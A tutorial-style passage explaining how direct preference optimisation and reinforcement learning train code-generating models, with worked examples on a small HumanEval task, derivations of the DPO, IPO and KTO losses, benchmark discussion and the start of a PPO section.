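# Direct preference optimisation and reinforcement learning for training code-generating models

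## What does it mean to train a code model from feedback?

A code model is a language model that produces computer programs from a description of a task. Developers first train it to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of public code and prose, and then in worked solutions to programming tasks. Training from feedback follows. A model, usually the one in training, produces candidate programs, a person or a set of tests judges them, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that the better programs become more likely. Two families of algorithm dominate this stage. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) learns from pairs of a better and a worse program. Reinforcement learning (RL) samples programs during training, scores them and reinforces the better ones.

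### A small task and the model's chances on it

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), which introduced OpenAI's Codex model, includes a task small enough to follow in detail. The task is to write a function that takes a list of whole numbers and adds up the odd numbers at even positions, counting positions from zero. Here are two attempts.

```python
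# Program A
def solution(lst):
    return sum(v for i, v in enumerate(lst) if i % 2 == 0 and v % 2 == 1)

# Program B
def solution(lst):
    return sum(v for i, v in enumerate(lst) if i % 2 == 0)
```

Program B lacks the check that the number is odd. The task description contains three examples, which can serve as tests:

| Input | Correct answer | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|---|
| [5, 8, 7, 1] | 12 | 12 | 12 |
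| [3, 3, 3, 3, 3] | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| [30, 13, 24, 321] | 0 | 0 | 54 |

Program B fails only the last test. In the other two lists, every number at an even position is odd, so the missing check makes no difference.

A model facing this task does not hold a single answer. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, draws one, appends it to the text and repeats. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, write the probability of a whole response as a product over its tokens:

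$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the task, $y$ the program, $y_t$ its $t$-th token, $y_{<t}$ the tokens before it, and $\theta$ the model's adjustable parameters. RL researchers call such a distribution a policy, and "the policy" is the usual name for the model in training.

A program's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it shrinks quickly with length. If a program has 40 tokens and the policy gives each of them probability 0.95, the whole program has a probability of only about 0.13. Many different programs solve the task, though, including a plain loop and a slice that takes every second element, and the chance of success is the sum of all their probabilities. Training from feedback is meant to raise this chance. Chen and colleagues put it at 0.17 for the largest Codex model, which had 12 billion parameters. On an easier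 task, adding one to each element of a list, it was 0.9. On a harder one, decoding a string whose letters another function had shifted in groups of three, it was 0.005.

### What imitation teaches, and what it leaves out

A code model has most of its ability before it is trained on feedback. It learns programming languages, and the prose people use to describe tasks, during pretraining, the long first stage of next-token prediction. OpenAI made Codex by further training GPT models on 159 GB of Python files from GitHub. Codex solved 28.8% of the 164 problems in Chen and colleagues' test set with one attempt at each, while GPT-3, without the extra training, solved none.

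Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then narrows the model to the job by training it to imitate given solutions. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $y$ is now the reference solution, so the loss falls as the policy gives that solution more probability. When the Codex team fine-tuned on correct standalone functions, the one-attempt score rose from 28.8% to 37.7%. Imitation is a strong baseline, and any feedback method has to justify its cost against it.

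Le, Wang and colleagues (2022) identify two limits of SFT in *CodeRL*. First, the model is trained only on correct prefixes. During SFT it predicts token 20 from the first 19 tokens of the reference solution, but in use it predicts token 20 from 19 tokens it generated itself, some of which may be wrong. It has not been trained to continue from mistakes, so errors accumulate. Second, the loss does not use tests, even though tests determine whether the finished program counts as correct.

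In the running task, suppose program A is the reference solution. The loss pushes the policy away from stopping after the position check, which would give program B, but also away from opening with a plain loop, which would be correct. It doesn't distinguish harmless departures from the reference from those that make the program wrong, and program B never appears in the data labelled as wrong. Similarity to a reference is generally a poor guide to correctness. When Chen and colleagues scored Codex's programs by textual similarity to the reference solutions, the scores of right and wrong programs overlapped heavily.

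### Two kinds of feedback and two ways to use it

One remedy is to ask people to compare programs. If someone is shown programs A and B and prefers A, the two form a preference pair, with A as the chosen program and B as the rejected one. Comparisons need no formal definition of quality, which is why they became the standard feedback for chat assistants. However, a comparison only ranks the two programs, so one is chosen even if both are wrong.

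The other remedy is to run the program against tests, which gives an absolute verdict and needs no human attention once the tests exist. Le and colleagues scored the outcome: −1 if the program does not compile, −0.6 if it crashes, −0.3 if it fails any test, and +1 if it passes them all. On that scale program A earns +1 and program B −0.3, even though B passes two of the three tests. Unlike people, tests cannot detect clumsy code, so two passing programs score the same even if one is much clumsier. A generated program may also damage the machine that runs it, so Chen and colleagues built an isolated environment, called a sandbox, to run such programs safely.

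DPO trains directly on stored pairs of programs, raising the probability of the chosen program relative to the rejected one. RL samples new programs from the policy, scores each one, and makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Two RL algorithms are common in this field. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) limits the size of each update and usually trains a second network to predict reward. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) compares several samples for the same task instead of training a second network.

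Both methods can use more than one kind of feedback. Tests can label pairs for DPO, as they would with A and B. Human comparisons can be used in RL to train a reward model, a network that predicts how good a response is. Xu and colleagues note that RL can skip the reward model when a true reward is already available. This is usually the case with code, which matters for the comparison because one of DPO's main attractions was that it doesn't need a reward model.

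### The shared goal

Both methods start from the same objective. In words: make the expected reward as high as possible, minus a charge for moving away from a reference model, usually the model as it stood after SFT. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the paper that introduced DPO, seek the parameters $\theta$ that maximise

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

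The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ is over tasks $x$ from a dataset and programs $y$ from the policy, $r$ is the reward, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it is the average of $\log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ over programs from the policy. It is zero when the policy and reference model assign the same probabilities, and it grows as the policy assigns more probability to programs that are unlikely under the reference model. The weight β sets how strongly the objective penalises this divergence.

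The running task shows how the two terms trade off. Let the reward be 1 for passing and 0 for failing, and let the reference model pass with probability 0.17. A policy identical to the reference model then has an expected reward of 0.17 and no penalty, so its total is 0.17. A policy that always passes, while keeping the correct programs in their original proportions, has a divergence of ln(1/0.17), about 1.77. With β = 0.1 its total is 1 − 0.18 = 0.82, much better than the reference model's. With β = 1 its total is −0.77, worse than the reference model's, and the best available policy passes only about 36% of the time.

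The training objective depends on how the policy spreads probability over correct programs, as well as on its pass rate. If the policy always writes the same correct program, to which the reference model gave probability 0.01, it passes every time, but its KL divergence from the reference model is ln 100, about 4.61. The KL penalty therefore favours a policy that keeps several ways of solving the task.

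Rafailov and colleagues use the penalty to preserve this variety and to keep the policy in the region where the reward model is accurate. The second reason is much weaker when the reward comes from tests, because there is no learned reward model, though tests can also be wrong. Some recent recipes drop the penalty. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), which trains a model with RL on mathematics before moving to other subjects, omits it to encourage exploration. The formula is best read as the common starting point of DPO and RL, with β sometimes set to zero in RL.

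DPO and RL may produce different models even when they share an objective. DPO trains on a finite set of preference pairs and RL uses a finite number of samples and updates, so either may stop well short of the optimum.

### Counting successes

Researchers usually report success as pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled programs passes all tests. Drawing exactly k programs and checking for a success gives a noisy answer. Chen and colleagues instead draw a larger number n for each task (200 in their paper), count the c that pass, and compute

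$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

averaged over all tasks. The fraction is the share of possible k-program selections that contain only failures.

Suppose a model writes 10 programs for the running task and 2 of them pass. There are 120 ways to pick 3 programs from the 10, and 56 ways to pick 3 from the 8 failures, so pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or about 0.53. The simpler formula, 1 − (1 − 0.2)³, gives 0.49 and is too low on average. Codex's actual pass@1 is 0.17, which would be 34 passes in 200, and at that rate pass@10 is about 0.85.

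The choice of k changes what a score measures. Codex solved 28.8% of problems with one sample and 70.2% with 100, but achieving the higher figure in practice requires a way to pick out the working program, such as running the tests. Chen and colleagues also found that the best sampling temperature, which controls how varied the model's choices are, rose with k. For one mid-sized model it was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. More variety makes a single attempt less accurate but raises the chance that at least one of many attempts succeeds. A training method can therefore raise pass@1 by making the policy favour solutions it already finds, without improving pass@100.

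Six benchmarks appear again and again in comparisons of DPO and RL:

- **HumanEval**, from Chen and colleagues, tests short Python functions on 164 hand-written problems, with 7.7 tests each on average. The running task is one of them.
- **MBPP** (Mostly Basic Programming Problems), from Austin, Odena and colleagues (2021), in *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*, has 974 Python tasks for entry-level programmers, with three tests each.
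- **APPS**, which *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS* (2021) introduced, collects 10,000 problems from coding websites, from introductory exercises to collegiate competitions.
- **CodeContests**, from *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022), covers competitive programming, with every training problem older than every evaluation problem and with extra generated tests to catch wrong programs.
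- **LiveCodeBench**, from Jain, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LiveCodeBench*, gathers contest problems with their release dates, so that evaluators can use only problems newer than a model's training data.
- **SWE-bench**, from Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, asks a model to resolve 2,294 real issues from 12 Python repositories by editing the codebase. The repository's own tests check the result.

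HumanEval and MBPP are now too easy to distinguish between strong models. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey, reports that the best HumanEval success rates exceed 95%. High HumanEval scores may also reflect overfitting. Jain and colleagues found that some models, mostly fine-tuned open ones, did well on HumanEval but poorly on LiveCodeBench. A gain on HumanEval may still be useful evidence about a training method applied to a small model, but the same gain on new contest problems is stronger evidence.

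Harder benchmarks also become less useful over time. The best model in the original SWE-bench paper, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the issues. By early 2026 the leading score on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 problems that engineers had checked, was 80.9%, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). OpenAI stopped reporting the score because of faulty tests and signs that models had seen the solutions in training, and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. Scores on that benchmark then rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

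### How the methods arrived

Learning from comparisons came first. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents for Atari games and simulated robots using people's choices between pairs of short stretches of behaviour. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the idea to GPT-3 in three steps: SFT on demonstrations, training a reward model on human rankings, then PPO. Later that year, Le and colleagues replaced human judges with unit tests, and their CodeRL models reached a little over 2% pass@1 on APPS, a record at the time. DPO followed in 2023 as a simpler way to learn from human comparisons. In *DeepSeekMath*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced GRPO for mathematical reasoning, which uses less memory than PPO because it removes PPO's second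 network. GRPO became popular partly through the success of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in 2025. From that year, developers ran RL at large scale on rewards that a computer can check, and test results were the natural choice for code.

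## How does direct preference optimisation learn from pairs of programs?

DPO derives its training loss algebraically from the shared objective. For any given reward, the best policy has an exact formula, which can be rearranged to express the reward in terms of the policy. Substituting this expression into a standard model of how people compare two things gives a loss that contains only probabilities a language model can compute, so DPO does not need a reward model. Rafailov and colleagues worked this out for human comparisons of prose, but the argument holds for any text, including programs.

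### From comparisons to rewards

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that every program has a hidden reward $r$, and that the chance of one program beating another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(\text{program 1 beats program 2}) = \sigma(r_1 - r_2)$$

Here $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the rewards of the two programs, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Two programs with equal rewards each win half the time. A program whose reward is higher by 1 wins about 73% of the time, and one whose reward is higher by 3 wins about 95% of the time.

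Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, derive the Bradley–Terry formula from a model in which a judge perceives each reward plus a random error and picks the option with the higher total. The formula follows exactly if the errors are independent and have a standard Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve). Random error is plausible for people, who disagree with each other and with themselves, but it fits tests badly, because a program that passes always beats one that fails.

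To train a reward model on comparisons, developers minimise the loss $-\log \sigma(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-))$, where $y^+$ is the chosen program and $y^-$ the rejected one. DPO uses the same loss but replaces the reward $r$.

### The best policy for a given reward

For a single task, the shared objective is the average of $r(x,y) - \beta \log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ over programs from the policy. Dividing by −β turns maximising this into minimising

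$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \frac{1}{\beta} r(x,y)\right]$$

Now define a new distribution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The normalising constant $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. With this definition, the quantity to minimise becomes $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. The second term doesn't depend on the policy, and the KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is $\pi^*$.

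The best policy multiplies each program's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescales the results to sum to 1. This gives the 36% pass rate mentioned earlier for the odd-numbers task at β = 1. Passing programs earn a reward of 1, so their total rises from 0.17 to 0.46, while the failing programs' total stays at 0.83, and 0.46 is 36% of the sum. With β = 0.1, the multiplier for passing programs is about 22,000 and the policy passes 99.98% of the time.

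The formula is hard to use directly, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every program the model could possibly write.

### How the constant cancels

Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\left[\log Z(x) + \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

The awkward constant is still there, but it depends only on the task. Two programs for the same task have the same $Z(x)$, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between their rewards, so the constant disappears. Replacing $\pi^*$ with the policy in training gives the DPO loss:

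$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

averaged over the preference pairs. Rafailov and colleagues call the quantity $\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ the implicit reward. It measures how far training has raised or lowered a program's probability, and the loss falls as the chosen program's implicit reward pulls ahead of the rejected one's. The difference between the two is the margin.

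The constant can be dropped because adding the same number, such as 5, to the reward of every program for one task changes neither the comparisons nor the best policy. Rafailov and colleagues also prove that every reward function equals some policy's implicit reward, up to shifts of this kind, provided that the reference model gives every response a probability above zero.

### A worked pair

Suppose a preference pair has one passing and one failing program, and β is 0.1, the default in Rafailov and colleagues' experiments. The logarithms are natural.

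| | Passing program | Failing program |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability under the reference model | −20 | −18 |
| Log-probability after training | −21 | −30 |
| Change | −1 | −12 |
| Implicit reward (β × change) | −0.1 | −1.2 |

Before training, the policy equals the reference model, so both implicit rewards are zero and the loss is −log σ(0), about 0.693. After training, the margin is −0.1 − (−1.2) = 1.1, and the loss is −log σ(1.1), about 0.287.

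The failing program started out 7.4 times as likely as the passing one. By the end, the passing program is about 8,100 times as likely as the failing one, but it has itself become less likely than it was at the start, by a factor of 2.7. The loss doesn't penalise this drop because it depends only on the gap between the two programs' changes in log-probability. A policy that raised the passing program's log-probability to −17 and lowered the failing one's to −26 would have the same margin and the same loss, but on this evidence it would be much better at writing correct programs.

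The lost probability has to go to other programs, and the pair carries no information about whether those are correct. Xu and colleagues give an example with three possible answers, where the data contain a single pair in which answer 1 is preferred to answer 2. A policy that gives answer 1 a probability of 0.1, answer 2 zero and answer 3 the remaining 0.9 achieves the lowest possible DPO loss, even though answer 3 appears nowhere in the data. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) note in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* that DPO has no theoretical guarantee linking a fall in the loss to a rise in expected reward. The derivation guarantees only that the ideal policy minimises the loss when the Bradley–Terry model holds, so a policy with a low loss may still be far from ideal.

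### What one update does

The gradient, which gives the direction of each training step, is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y^-) - \hat r_\theta(x,y^+)\big)\Big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)\Big]$$

The term in brackets pushes the chosen program's probability up and the rejected program's down with equal weight. The factor in front, between 0 and 1, sets the size of both pushes. It is 0.5 at the start of training, drops to 0.25 once the pair in the worked example reaches its margin of 1.1, and would be 0.75 if the margin were −1.1. Training therefore gives more weight to pairs that the implicit reward ranks wrongly than to those it already ranks well.

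"Wrongly" here means relative to the reference model, because the weight depends only on how training has changed the programs' probabilities. In the worked pair, the failing program starts out far more likely, yet the weight is 0.5, the same as for a pair in which the reference model already favours the passing program.

Rafailov and colleagues tested a version without the weight, which raises the log-probability of chosen responses and lowers that of rejected ones. On a task of summarising forum posts, its output degenerated into repetitions of the word "when". A log-probability has no lower limit, so training without the weight can keep lowering it indefinitely. The weight shrinks these updates as the margin grows, and is below 0.01 at a margin of 5.

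Lowering the probability of rejected programs is still useful. In *Aligning CodeLLMs with Direct Preference Optimization*, Miao, Gao and colleagues (2024) trained three code models of about 7 billion parameters on pairs labelled by running tests. They compared DPO with fine-tuning on the chosen programs alone. CodeQwen1.5's pass@1 on HumanEval was 82.9% before either method, 79.3% after fine-tuning on the chosen programs and 87.8% after DPO. For the other two models, fine-tuning on the chosen programs also brought no gain on HumanEval, while DPO added about 2 and 4 points. The models are small and the benchmark is easy, but both methods used the same chosen programs, so the difference comes from the rejected programs and the loss that uses them.

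### Other losses on the same pair

Later researchers changed the loss, mostly to fix weaknesses visible in the example pair. The table gives the values of four losses for the policy before and after the training in the example. Lower is better, and only numbers in the same row are comparable.

| Loss | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| DPO (β = 0.1) | 0.693 | 0.287 |
| IPO (τ = 0.1) | 25 | 36 |
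| KTO (β = 0.1, both programs added together) | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| DPO plus a likelihood term (α = 1) | 20.69 | 21.29 |

Under IPO, and under DPO with a likelihood term, the trained policy is worse than the untrained one.

### IPO: a target for the margin

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, examine what happens when one answer always beats another. In the Bradley–Terry model, an answer wins with probability 1 only if its reward is infinitely higher. The best policy then gives the losing answer zero probability, however large β is, so the KL penalty has no effect on that pair.

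Labels from tests are always of this kind, so the problem is more serious for code than for chat, and DPO and RL can lead to different policies on the same tests. With a reward of 1 for passing and β = 1, the best policy under the shared objective still fails 64% of the time. DPO on test-labelled pairs pushes the probability of the failing programs in its data towards zero at any β, because a pair records which program is better but not by how much.

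Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues' remedy is identity preference optimisation (IPO). DPO in effect maximises the log-odds of winning, which have no upper limit. IPO maximises the probability of winning, which cannot exceed 1, so the KL penalty keeps its force. The resulting loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \left(\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)} - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2$$

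up to a constant factor, with τ in the role of β. The gap between the two log-ratios now has a target, which is 5 when τ = 0.1. In the worked pair the gap starts at 0, which is 5 short of the target, and ends at 11, which is 6 too far. The squares of 5 and 6 are the 25 and 36 in the table, and the next IPO update would pull the gap back.

A fixed target can also be too small. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) points out that the target must exceed the reference model's bias towards the rejected response. In the worked pair that bias is 2, so a target of 5 makes the passing program more likely than the failing one. With τ = 0.5 the target is only 1, and a policy with zero IPO loss would still make the failing program 2.7 times as likely as the passing one.

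Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested the theory on toy problems with three or four possible answers and no language model, and the results supported it. In one experiment, DPO put all its probability on the winning answer at every setting of τ, while IPO stayed near the reference model when τ was large. The researchers acknowledge that stopping training early also limits the problem. Early stopping may be enough for a developer who trains for a single short round.

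### KTO: single programs instead of pairs

Tests are run on each program separately, but DPO needs pairs in which one program is better than the other, so some test results go unused. If a model writes eight programs for a hard task and all eight fail, DPO has nothing to learn from. In *KTO*, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) introduced Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), which could use all eight because it needs only a label of good or bad on each response. The method is named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point.

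Write $\rho = \log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ for the change in a program's log-probability. The KTO loss is

$$\lambda_D\big[1 - \sigma(\beta(\rho - z_0))\big] \ \text{for a good program,} \qquad \lambda_U\big[1 - \sigma(\beta(z_0 - \rho))\big] \ \text{for a bad one}$$

The reference point $z_0$ represents the policy's overall KL divergence from the reference model. Measuring it by sampling would be slow, so Ethayarajh and colleagues approximate it. They pair each task in a batch with a response to a different task, average the log-ratios, and set the average to zero if it is negative. A good program's loss then falls below its starting value only if the policy has raised the program's log-probability by more than $z_0$.

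With $z_0 = 0$ and both weights equal to 1, each program in the worked pair starts with a loss of 0.5. The failing program's loss falls to 0.23 and the passing program's rises to 0.525, so the total loss still falls, as the table shows. KTO therefore applies a separate penalty when the passing program's probability falls, but doesn't rule out that fall.

The weights $\lambda_D$ for good examples and $\lambda_U$ for bad ones compensate for unequal numbers of each. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend that $\lambda_D$ times the number of good examples be 1 to 1.5 times $\lambda_U$ times the number of bad ones. With ten failing programs for every passing one, setting $\lambda_U = 1$ would put $\lambda_D$ between 10 and 15. Examples with extreme implicit rewards contribute almost nothing to the update, which protects the model from wrong labels but can also mean that it never learns from the hardest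 examples.

The evidence on code is thin. Ethayarajh and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset whose labels did not come from running programs. On HumanEval, DPO scored 30.1%, no better than SFT, and KTO scored 30.9%, or about one more problem out of 164. The gap between DPO and KTO was much larger on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where DPO scored 40.0% and KTO 53.5%.

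### A likelihood term to keep the chosen program probable

A more direct repair adds the SFT loss on the chosen program to the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \alpha \log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)$$

In the worked pair the DPO loss falls by 0.41, while the log-probability of the passing program drops by 1. For any α above 0.41, the training in the example therefore makes the combined loss worse, and the policy has to find another way to separate the two programs. (This assumes that the term is a sum over tokens. Dividing it by the program's length would call for a larger α.)

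*Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (2024) introduced this term for reasoning problems. On GSM8K, the log-probability of chosen answers fell during plain DPO, especially if the model had already gone through SFT on those answers. When the loss included the term, the log-probability rose and accuracy was higher. SFT alone was not enough, because it raised the probability of rejected answers almost as much as that of chosen ones, even though it trained only on the chosen ones. The likelihood term keeps the probability of the chosen answer high, while the DPO term separates it from similar wrong answers.

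The weight α must be chosen carefully. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) maps the combined loss for several values of α and finds that training behaves well at α = 1 but goes to extremes at α = 10. It also warns that the model can overfit when the likelihood term dominates, a familiar weakness of imitation.

### Focused-DPO: more weight on the tokens that differ

Two programs for the same task often differ in only a few places. *Focused-DPO* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with 20 programs from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The programs had similar beginnings and endings, and their correctness depended largely on a short stretch in between. When the model continued from a correct version of that stretch, 90% of the programs were right, compared with 3% when it continued from a wrong version.

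Focused-DPO splits each pair into a shared beginning, a middle that differs and a shared ending. The shared beginning has no effect even in ordinary DPO, because the same tokens in the same context contribute equally to both sides of the margin and cancel. Focused-DPO doubles the weight of the middle in both programs. It also drops the ending of the rejected program but keeps that of the chosen one, so the loss still includes some tokens that the two programs share.

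Programs A and B from the odd-numbers task are identical up to `i % 2 == 0`. Program A continues with `and v % 2 == 1` and a closing bracket, while program B goes straight to the bracket. The check that B lacks is the middle of A and gets double weight, while the middle of B is empty. The example also shows a limit of the method, because the loss leaves out the rejected ending, which contains B's actual mistake of closing the bracket too soon. Training still lowers the probability of that bracket, but only indirectly, because raising the probability of `and` at that position leaves less for other tokens.

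To find suitable pairs, Zhang and colleagues had the model write ten programs and ten tests per task, ranked the programs by which tests they passed, and favoured pairs that differed greatly in rank and shared long stretches of code. This produced 5,000 training examples. They report a 42.86% relative improvement on the hardest LiveCodeBench problems for a Qwen model that had already been through DPO. On very hard problems, a relative figure can make a small gain look large, since going from 7 solved problems to 10 would give the same percentage.

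### Offline, semi-online and online DPO

All these losses take programs as given, and a developer can decide separately where the programs come from and how often to replace them. With tests as the judge, the full procedure is a loop:

1. A generator, which is a copy of the policy, writes several programs for each task.
2. The tests sort them into passes and failures. The developer picks one of each at random as a pair, and skips the task if all the programs passed or all failed.
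3. The policy takes *s* update steps on the DPO loss.
4. The developer copies the policy's current parameters into the generator and returns to step 1.

Lanchantin and colleagues use the number *s* to define the three regimes. For a run of 1,000 updates, they look like this:

| Regime | Updates between copies (*s*) | Rounds of program writing |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | No copying after the start | 1 |
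| Semi-online | 100 | 10 |
| Semi-online | 10 | 100 |
| Online | 1 | 1,000 |

The original form of DPO is offline, meaning that it trains on a fixed set of pairs. In Miao and colleagues' procedure for code, each model wrote eight programs per task, and the test results were used to form about 3,000 pairs for training. They call this "on-policy" because the pairs came from the model being trained, but that is strictly true only at the first update. After that, the programs no longer come from the current policy. Offline DPO can also use pairs from other models or from people. If the model that wrote them is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues advise first fine-tuning on the chosen responses and using the result as the reference model, so that it resembles the source of the data.

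Semi-online DPO refreshes the pairs at intervals. In iterative DPO, the version with the longest intervals, the policy trains on the whole dataset before generating a new one. The generator receives the policy's latest weights only at these intervals, so in between it can write many programs in parallel without waiting for each update.

The reference model can stay fixed or change along with the generator, and Lanchantin and colleagues use both arrangements. The choice affects what β controls. With a fixed reference model, the implicit reward measures the total change since training began. If the reference model is replaced whenever the generator is updated, the implicit rewards return to zero each time, and the policy can move a long way from its starting point in a series of small steps.

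Online DPO generates new pairs from the current policy at every update. In chat training, a reward model usually ranks them, as *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) describes. For code, tests can rank them instead. Online DPO lacks the convenience of a fixed dataset, because it samples, scores and updates in the same cycle as RL. It differs from RL only in how the scores enter the loss.

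## How does reinforcement learning learn from scored programs?

DPO uses test results only to decide which program in a pair is better. In RL the score itself enters the update, as a number that sets how hard, and in which direction, training pushes a program's probability. One training step goes as follows:

1. The policy writes one or more programs for each task in a batch.
2. The tests, or a reward model, score each program.
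3. The algorithm converts the scores into advantages. A program's advantage is how much better it scored than expected.
4. An update makes programs with positive advantages more likely and programs with negative advantages less likely.
5. The updated policy writes the programs for the next step.

RL algorithms for code differ mostly in steps 3 and 4. Step 2 works with any automatic judge. For example, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) replaces tests with a compiler and a proof checker, for programs written in the Dafny language with machine-checkable proofs of correctness.

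### The policy gradient

Gradient training can't use a test result directly. A program passes or fails, and a tiny change to the model's parameters doesn't alter that verdict. It does alter the probability that the model writes the program. For one task, the expected reward is the sum of $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)$ over all programs, and its gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y) = \sum_y r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

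The last step uses the identity $\nabla \pi = \pi \nabla \log \pi$. The result is an average over programs the policy generates, so we can estimate it from a few samples. *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives the update as $\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta \hat g$, where $\hat g$ is this estimate and the learning rate $\eta$ sets the step size. Researchers call this basic method REINFORCE.

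If passing earns a reward of 1 and failing earns 0, failing programs contribute nothing to the gradient, and each passing program contributes the same as SFT on that program would. In this simplest form, RL trains the policy to imitate its own passing programs, which are sampled anew at every step.

### Why a baseline reduces noise

The estimate is right on average but can be very noisy. For example, a toy policy might have a single parameter, the log-odds of passing, and pass a quarter of the time. The gradient of the log-probability is then 0.75 for a pass and −0.25 for a failure. The table shows what one sample adds to the parameter under different rewards.

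| Reward for failing, passing | Baseline | A pass adds | A failure adds | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | None | 0.75 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.32 |
| 10, 11 | None | 8.25 | −2.5 | 0.19 | 4.65 |
| Either of these | Average reward | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.22 |

Adding 10 to the rewards for passes and failures doesn't change which programs are better or the average update. But each sampled failure now strongly pushes the model towards repeating it, and this is corrected only in the long run, by the slightly stronger push from passes. Subtracting the average reward removes this problem.

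Subtracting a number from the reward doesn't change the average gradient, as long as the number doesn't depend on the sampled program. Probabilities always add up to one, so the average of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ over the policy's own samples is zero, and it stays zero when multiplied by such a number. The number is called a baseline, and the reward minus the baseline is called the advantage.

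### The reward in PPO

PPO estimates a baseline at every token and usually subtracts the KL penalty from the reward.

Reinforcement learning for language models originally used rewards from a reward model. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Filtration for RLHF to Mitigate Noise in Reward Models*, built a reward model for code by adding an output layer to the SFT model and training it with the Bradley–Terry loss. For each of 7,000 tasks, they sampled five programs and kept the two that differed most textually. The reward model's scores matched correctness reasonably well when they were high or low, but less well in between. The researchers therefore discarded programs with middling scores before each PPO update. When they kept only the highest- and lowest-scoring programs for each task, the fit between reward and actual correctness ($R^2$) rose from 0.886 to 0.952 for programs from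 the SFT model.

The KL penalty enters token by token. Every token costs

$$\beta\big(\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

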